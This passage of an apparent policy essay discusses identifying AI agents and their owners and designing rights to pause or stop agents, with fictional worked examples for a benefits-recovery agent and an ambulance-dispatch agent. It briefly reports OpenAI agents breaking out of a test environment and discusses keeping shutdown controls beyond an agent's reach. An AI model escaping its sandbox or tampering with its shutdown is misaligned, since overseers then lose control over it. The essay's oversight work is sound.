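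According to the index, nearly all the products rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so complaints to these three companies could in principle reach the model behind most of them. But responsibility is hard to assign. With a product such as Breeze, HubSpot supplies the platform and a business customer configures the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so each could honestly tell a complainant that the other may be at fault.

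People with full control of an agent can misjudge it too. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be caught in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. The stop was a mistake, because a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers later set up a real loop on purpose, and the two agents kept exchanging messages and using computing time for at least nine days before the owner stepped in.

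### Identifying an agent and reaching its owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to link an agent to someone who can answer for it. *Identity binding* means verifying a person's or organisation's identity and linking it to a particular agent or its actions. *Certification* would provide assurance about how the agent behaves. An *agent ID* would hold this and other information about one running copy of an agent.

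The link between an agent's ID and its owner need not be public. Number plates work similarly, since a pedestrian can note a car's number without learning the driver's name. With such a system, Shambaugh could have sent MJ Rathbun's ID to the register's keeper, who could have contacted the owner within hours without exposing the owner to public anger.

The same proposal includes communication channels reserved for agents. Perez notes that a provider could shut these down without cutting off human users. If GitHub received agents' requests through a separate channel, it could suspend that channel during an attack while people kept working. The individual ID still matters because suspending the whole channel would be too broad a response to one badly behaved agent.

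Parts of this already exist. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that attached a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. The site's operator then knows to contact OpenAI, which can presumably work out which user's task was responsible. By contrast, Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site, and Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action over this.

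Work on standards picked up in 2026. In February NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative prioritising agents' identity, authorisation and security. In March the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate and coordinate tasks, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The same overview lists services that help organisations manage their agents' identities and access, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

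These services should make it easier for a company to find and disable its own agents. They help outsiders much less unless the company also shows them the agent's identity and responds when they use it. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent, and no US federal law on AI identity. It also found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable for what an autonomous agent does.

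A more specific identifier allows a narrower stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting ID for each running copy of an agent, linked to the people or organisations it acts for, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. Suppose an insurer runs 50 copies of a claims agent and one has picked up a faulty instruction. If the ID identifies only the product, a claimant's complaint might halt all 50, whereas an ID for each copy would allow the other 49 to keep working.

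An identifier also has to be hard to forge. Otherwise an attacker could trick people into having a competitor's agent stopped by sending them abusive messages under its ID. A signature like ChatGPT Agent's would prevent that as long as the signing key stayed secret.

The larger weakness is that the agents most likely to cause harm may have no ID. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents have one, and 1% of those cause harm, compared with 10% of the other 100. Nine harmful agents can then be traced and ten cannot. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, so they might not have shown Hugging Face an ID even if OpenAI had given them one.

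Shambaugh therefore wants platforms to be required to enforce rules on identification and ownership. A site such as GitHub could refuse contributions from unregistered agents, which would give owners a reason to register. Some owners would instead pass their agents off as people, and the site would have to detect these agents without blocking human contributors whose behaviour looked automated.

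## Designing a stop right for AI agents: two worked examples

Even when people can find out which agent harmed them and who runs it, someone still has to decide how much they may stop, for how long and on what evidence. Recent proposals for governing agents mostly leave this open. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want "human operators" to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point. They leave for future research the problem of harm to people who have no part in running the agent.

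The two agents below and the figures about them are fictional. The schemes for stopping them are new, but most of their parts come from existing institutions.

### Agent A: recovering overpaid benefits

Agent A works for a benefits agency and recovers overpayments from 100,000 claimants, who owe £1,000 on average. It demands repayment, deducts money from benefits, deducts it from wages, agrees repayment plans, and passes cases to debt collectors. It takes about 2,000 actions of each type a day.

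Pausing the agent costs little because the claimants still owe the money afterwards. At 5% interest, postponing the recovery of £100 million by a day costs about £13,700. Some debts will become uncollectable in the meantime, so a one-day pause costs roughly £15,000 if it covers all the agent's actions, or £3,000 if it covers one type of action.

Suppose a fault in one type of action wrongs 320 people a day, and each loses £150 in bank charges, missed rent and time, for a total of £48,000 a day. Pausing that type of action is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 3,000/48,000, or about 6%. Halting everything is worthwhile only if the chance is above 31%.

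Britain had a similar problem in 2025 with ordinary data matching rather than an AI agent. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared child benefit records with travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one. About 38% of the claimants were ineligible, while 59% were eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. HMRC had made that check first in its pilot, but moved it to the end because it considered the check too complicated for its temporary staff.

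Suspending payments was the cautious choice for the taxpayer but not for the families. Agent A's safe state must therefore stop only recovery. While a case is on hold, the agency keeps paying benefits and crediting the repayments it receives, and it adds no penalties.

### Freezing one case

Any claimant can freeze an action on their own case. The freeze takes effect immediately and lasts until someone outside the recovery team has reviewed the action. The claimant can't freeze the same action again without new evidence.

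Part of this already exists in British benefits law. According to CPAG's *Recovery action*, a page from the charity's benefits handbook, an appeal against an overpayment decision suspends recovery for some benefits. For Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, deductions continue and the claimant gets the money back if the appeal succeeds. The other model is the GDPR's right to restrict the use of disputed data, changed so that the restriction starts when the request arrives.

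A refund is not always a full remedy. Services Australia's *What happens if you've overpaid a Centrelink debt* says that the agency adds no interest to such refunds, and that people who lost money because of its error can claim compensation if they have evidence. Someone who missed a rent payment as a result may find the loss hard to prove.

If 5,000 claimants each freeze a £40 monthly repayment, the delay costs the agency about £830 a month in interest. But reviewing their cases, at 20 minutes each and £24 an hour, costs £40,000 and occupies 11 full-time staff for a month. If the agency employs too few reviewers, the freezes last longer and the agency bears the cost, which gives it a reason to hire more.

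### Pausing one type of action

If 20 verified claimants complain about the same type of action on one day, that type of action is paused for everyone. Amazon's staff similarly withdraw a product when they judge that complaints suggest a fault, but here reaching 20 claimants triggers the pause without an employee having to make that judgement.

Suppose claimants make mistaken complaints about one type of action independently of each other, at a steady average rate of eight a day. The daily number then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k complaints in a day is e^−8 × 8^k / k!. Summing this over every k from 20 upwards gives about 0.00025. A false pause would happen about once in eleven years for one type of action, or about once in two years across all five types.

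If one wronged person in ten complains, the fault that wrongs 320 people a day adds 32 complaints, for a total of 40. The rule would then miss the fault on a given day only about once in 5,700 times. Smaller faults are harder to detect:

| Complaints a day, including eight mistaken ones | People wronged a day | Chance of a pause on a given day | Average time to a pause | People wronged by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
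| 8 | 0 | 0.025% | 11 years | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | 2.1% | 47 days | 1,900 |
| 15 | 70 | 12% | 8 days | 550 |
| 20 | 120 | 53% | 2 days | 200 |
| 40 | 320 | 99.98% | 12 hours | 160 |

The smallest fault does the most damage, because it goes on for weeks before it triggers a pause. A second, weekly count fixes most of this. If 80 complaints in a calendar week also paused the action, the fault that brings 12 complaints a day would last about ten days instead of 47 and would wrong about 400 people. The weekly count would cause a false pause about once in 13 years.

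Small changes in the rule's wording can make false pauses much more common. If the rule counted complaints over any 24 hours instead of a calendar day, false pauses would come about every 17 months, because a cluster of 20 complaints that spanned midnight would also trigger one. The threshold also has to change with the workload. If the agent took twice as many actions and mistaken complaints rose to 16 a day, a threshold of 20 would cause a false pause about every five days. A threshold of 32 would bring that back to about once in ten years.

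### Halting everything for 48 hours

A representative can halt all recovery for 48 hours while an outside reviewer investigates. Claimants elect the representative, or a welfare charity appoints one if too few people vote. The role is based on the Swedish safety representative, whose disputed stops normally get an inspection within a day or so. The representative also needs access to the agent's records, since faults that affect several types of action may show up only there.

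The time limit is closer to what Perez proposes for emergency orders to halt agents. Such an order would state its reasons, the conditions for restarting, and who certifies that those conditions have been met. It would expire after a short period unless the authority renewed it on fresh evidence. Expiry protects the agency from a reviewer who never decides, but it also rewards an agency that stalls. The halt should therefore continue automatically if the agency withholds records the reviewer has asked for.

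A 48-hour halt costs £30,000. If the representative stops a fault on its first day that would have lasted two weeks, that saves £624,000 (13 days at £48,000 a day), enough to pay for about 20 mistaken halts. The representative can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, provided that some halts catch a serious fault that the complaint count has missed.

### Complaints that are not independent

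The eleven-year figure holds only if claimants make their mistakes separately, but one confusing letter can prompt many complaints at once. HMRC sent some families a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. By February 2026 it had handled over 22,500 calls about its 23,794 enquiries, though some people presumably called more than once.

Suppose a letter or a news story prompts 30 mistaken complaints on one day in 100, and other days bring slightly fewer than eight. The average is still eight a day, but false pauses now happen three or four times a year.

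The rule is still useful. If the serious fault is present on one day in 500, and complaints are independent, the chance that a pause reflects that fault is about 89%. With the confusing letters, it falls to about 17%, which is still well above the 6% at which pausing one type of action is worthwhile, but below the 31% needed for halting everything. A count of complaints should therefore never trigger more than a pause of one type.

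Twenty people who agree to complain on the same day can deliberately cause a pause whenever they like, and smaller groups can sometimes do it too. Twelve would be enough on about 55% of days, when honest mistakes would supply the other eight complaints. If the agency published a live count, five people could wait for a day with 15 complaints, which would come about six times a year, and add the last five.

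### What verification costs

The agency already knows its claimants, so it can check their identity cheaply. The check costs a few pence when they complain through their benefit account. When they complain by phone, it takes a clerk perhaps ten minutes, which costs about £4. With 40 mistaken complaints a day across all types, half of them by phone, these checks cost about £29,000 a year, roughly as much as one 48-hour halt.

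A larger drawback is that some people with good reason to complain will fail the check or give up. Suppose the check loses 15% of all complaints. A fault that would have brought 40 complaints a day still trips the rule almost at once, but one that would have brought 15 a day takes about four weeks to trip the daily count, instead of eight days.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the similar problem of how organisations that collect incident reports could handle a flood of spurious ones. It mentions personhood credentials as one option, which let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing who they are. These would stop one person from posing as 20 claimants, but would not stop 20 real people who had agreed to lie.

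Someone therefore has to check whether the complaints are justified. The outside reviewer could examine five of the 20 at random within four hours of a pause, and lift it if none is justified. A coordinated hoax would then cost the agency £500. For the fault that brings 40 complaints a day, about four in five complaints are justified, so the reviewer would wrongly lift the pause about once in 3,000 times. For the fault that brings 12 a day, only a third are justified, so the reviewer would wrongly lift it about 13% of the time.

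### Agent B: sending ambulances

Emergency services are approaching this kind of automation cautiously. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted to start with routine tasks such as transcription. A regional centre in Massachusetts is phasing in AI for non-emergency calls (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Agent B goes much further, answering 1,000 emergency calls a day, deciding how urgent each one is and sending the ambulances.

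Suppose that 50 of the calls are life-threatening, and each minute of delay adds two percentage points to those patients' risk of death. Halting the agent for half an hour would delay about one such call by an average of 15 minutes, causing about 0.3 deaths. If one resident in 100,000 pressed a public stop button by mistake each day, a city of a million would have ten halts and about three deaths a day.

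The right should therefore become a right to immediate human takeover. British railways made the same kind of change when they replaced the passenger's brake handle with an alarm to the driver. A takeover is safe only if enough trained people are ready. With dispatchers who spend six minutes on each call, the standard formula for queues gives these results:

| Dispatchers ready to take over | Average wait | Expected extra deaths in half an hour |
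|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 0.31 |
| 5 | 4.5 minutes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 64 seconds | 0.02 |
| 7 | 20 seconds | 0.007 |
| 8 | 7 seconds | 0.002 |

Four dispatchers can handle only 40 calls an hour and about 42 come in, so they would never catch up. On a night with twice as many calls, eight dispatchers would fall behind too.

Keeping eight dispatchers on duty around the clock takes at least 37 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. They could do other work until they are needed, but the fallback would still use up much of the saving from automation. A city that can't afford this fallback should not let an agent dispatch its ambulances. Perez proposes a similar legal duty, which would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption.

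The fallback also needs regular testing, because dispatchers will lose the skill if they never use it. On these figures, a one-hour drill each month with eight dispatchers would cause about one death every 18 years. A year of drills would do less than a fifth of the expected harm of one half-hour halt without a fallback.

### Who can call for a human

A caller can ask for a human dispatcher at any point in their own call. Like Martha's Rule, this brings in someone other than the decision-maker the caller doubts. Any ambulance already on its way keeps going, so a needless request takes a few minutes of a dispatcher's time and delays nobody as long as dispatchers are free.

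Ambulance crews, hospital emergency departments and the dispatcher on duty can order a takeover of the whole service. They see many calls, and they know what happens when the dispatch system fails. Callers can trigger a full takeover only indirectly, when dispatchers find that the agent made a serious mistake in three calls within an hour. If dispatchers normally find two such mistakes a day, at random times, this rule would cause a needless takeover about every five months.

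The human who takes over from the agent has to make a real decision. Casper and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who see repeated confirmation prompts begin to approve them without looking. A dispatcher who sees the agent's recommendation first may simply accept it, so it would be better for the dispatcher to hear the caller and choose a priority before seeing the agent's choice.

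### The rest of the specification

The remaining choices also have precedents:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Benefit account or a phone check | None for callers; staff credentials for a full takeover | Railway alarms, which anyone may use, while staff hold wider powers |
| Safe state | Benefits continue and recovery stops | Human dispatchers answer every call | Planned shutdown of chemical plants |
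| Actions under way | Finish recording payments already sent; hold unsent letters | Ambulances keep going | Toyota's fixed-position stop; the 737 MAX grounding, which let aircraft in the air land |
| Acknowledgement | A receipt within a minute, listing what has stopped | A human voice within ten seconds | California's 30-second rule for robotaxi companies |
| Retaliation | Recovery and fraud staff can't see who complained | Asking for a human never lowers a call's priority | Sweden's protection of safety representatives |
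| Abuse | Deliberate false complaints stop counting for a year | Existing penalties for hoax calls | Fines for misusing railway alarms; disqualification of Australian representatives |
| Restart authority | The outside reviewer | The duty manager, not the software supplier | Swedish inspectors; offshore managers who must record their reasons |
| Published logs | Complaints, pauses, errors and time to repay | Takeovers, time to a human and ambulance waits by district | NHS England's figures on Martha's Rule |

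Agent A should play no part in carrying out a stop. Casper and colleagues recommend shutdown controls that work outside the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot tamper with them. A separate system would check the complaint, withdraw Agent A's permission to make deductions and send the receipt.

Stopping also leaves earlier mistakes in place. Casper and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls the tools for doing so "rollback infrastructure". If the reviewer finds a fault, the benefits agency should refund everyone it affected, including the nine in ten who never complained.

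Restarting in stages limits the damage if the repair has not worked. When HMRC resumed its child benefit checks in March 2026, it opened at most 50 new cases a week, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls, and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. Agent A could similarly restart with 50 actions a day, with a person checking each one. If the fault still affected 16% of actions, the chance of it appearing in none of the 50 would be about one in 6,000.

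An obvious way to retaliate against claimants who complain is to investigate them for fraud. Hiding complaints from the fraud team helps prevent this, and the logs can be used to check whether it has worked. At eight complaints a day, about 1,440 people complain about one type of action in six months. If the agency normally investigates 2% of claimants in that time, about 29 of these people would be expected to face an investigation. A figure near 60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but retaliation might not be the cause, since people who complain may also have more complicated cases.

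The logs should include the average time for restoring payments, because HMRC could not give the auditors that figure. The agency should publish the complaint counts a week late so that attackers can't see a live total. It should also keep the originals where the agent can't alter them, as Perez recommends for essential records generally.

### Holding the operator to ransom

Operators could object that organised groups will use the right to extract concessions. Suppose 200 claimants, who owe £200,000 between them, threaten to keep pausing deductions unless the agency cancels their debts. Complaining in groups of 20, they can cause ten pauses, after which none of their complaints count for a year. At four hours each, the pauses cost the agency £5,000 in total, so it has no reason to cancel £200,000 of debt to avoid them.

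The individual freeze gives a group more leverage. If 20,000 claimants froze their cases at once, the reviews would cost £160,000 and take 11 staff about four months, during which many claimants would pay nothing. This would be a debt strike rather than a safety measure. The agency could settle identical objections with one test case, but it would still lose time, and an agency with tight finances might well bargain.

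A representative might also offer not to order a halt in return for concessions. But the reviewer can lift an unfounded halt within hours, and the representative can't order another one on the same evidence. The low number of disputed stops in Sweden is also reassuring. Agent B's callers can only ask for a person, and a ransom threat would be far more serious if they could stop the ambulances. They could still tie up the dispatchers with hoax calls, as they can in any emergency service today.

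### What a layperson can judge

Claimants can report a fact about themselves without understanding the agent. HMRC flagged people who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland and across the land border, because its travel data showed no return flight. Any of those families could have told HMRC that they lived in the UK.

HMRC noticed only after the main rollout had begun that the travel data for it covered absences over five years, instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. After widespread reports from affected families, HMRC agreed to give people a month to reply before suspending payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

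Claimants can also be wrong or dishonest about their own cases, as the 38% who were ineligible for child benefit suggest, so a freeze leads to a review and does not cancel the debt. Laypeople generally cannot judge how a stop would affect everyone else. A caller knows that their father is struggling to breathe, but not that the nearest ambulance is on its way to a cardiac arrest. For Agent B, the caller therefore supplies the information and a dispatcher decides what to do with it.

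### Harm that nobody notices

A stop right can't help people who don't know that anything is wrong. For more than two years, Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical emergency calls without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the warning went unaddressed, and that experts want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. If such a system ranked a caller too low, they would probably notice only that the ambulance was slow.

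The complaint rules depend heavily on how many people notice. If only one wronged claimant in 100 complained, instead of one in ten, the fault that wrongs 320 people a day would bring only about 11 complaints a day, including the mistaken ones. Even the weekly count would take about two weeks to catch it, and by then the agent would have wronged some 5,000 people. If nobody noticed, the fault could continue indefinitely.

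Telling people helps, so every letter from Agent A should explain that an AI agent took the action, what the agent relied on and how to freeze the action. But notices alone will not be enough, since few people knew about the patient service in North Wales even though it was widely advertised.

Random checks work better for common faults that people overlook. Suppose reviewers examine 50 of the 2,000 daily actions of one type and pause that type if they find four or more errors. The serious fault makes 16% of actions wrong, so the check would catch it on the first day about 97% of the time. If 1% of actions are normally wrong, the check would cause a false pause about once every 20 months. The reviews cost £400 a day for each type, which is several times the cost of verifying complaints but a small fraction of the £48,000 a day that the fault costs.

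Sampling will usually miss rare errors. If a fault wrongs five people out of 2,000, a sample of 50 will include any of them only about 12% of the time, and the reviewers would probably take such a case for an ordinary mistake. The individual freeze then protects people better, because only one person needs to notice the fault.

For Agent B, the choice of calls to check matters even more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily callers have an accent or a disability that makes them hard for the agent to understand, and it ranks five of them too low. Someone who listened to 100 random calls a day would hear one of these mistakes every two days on average. Listening to the 100 calls from that group would reveal all five. Ambulance waits by district could also show a pattern that no single caller can see. Seattle officials are considering tracking waits after concerns about AI-assisted triage, according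 to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).
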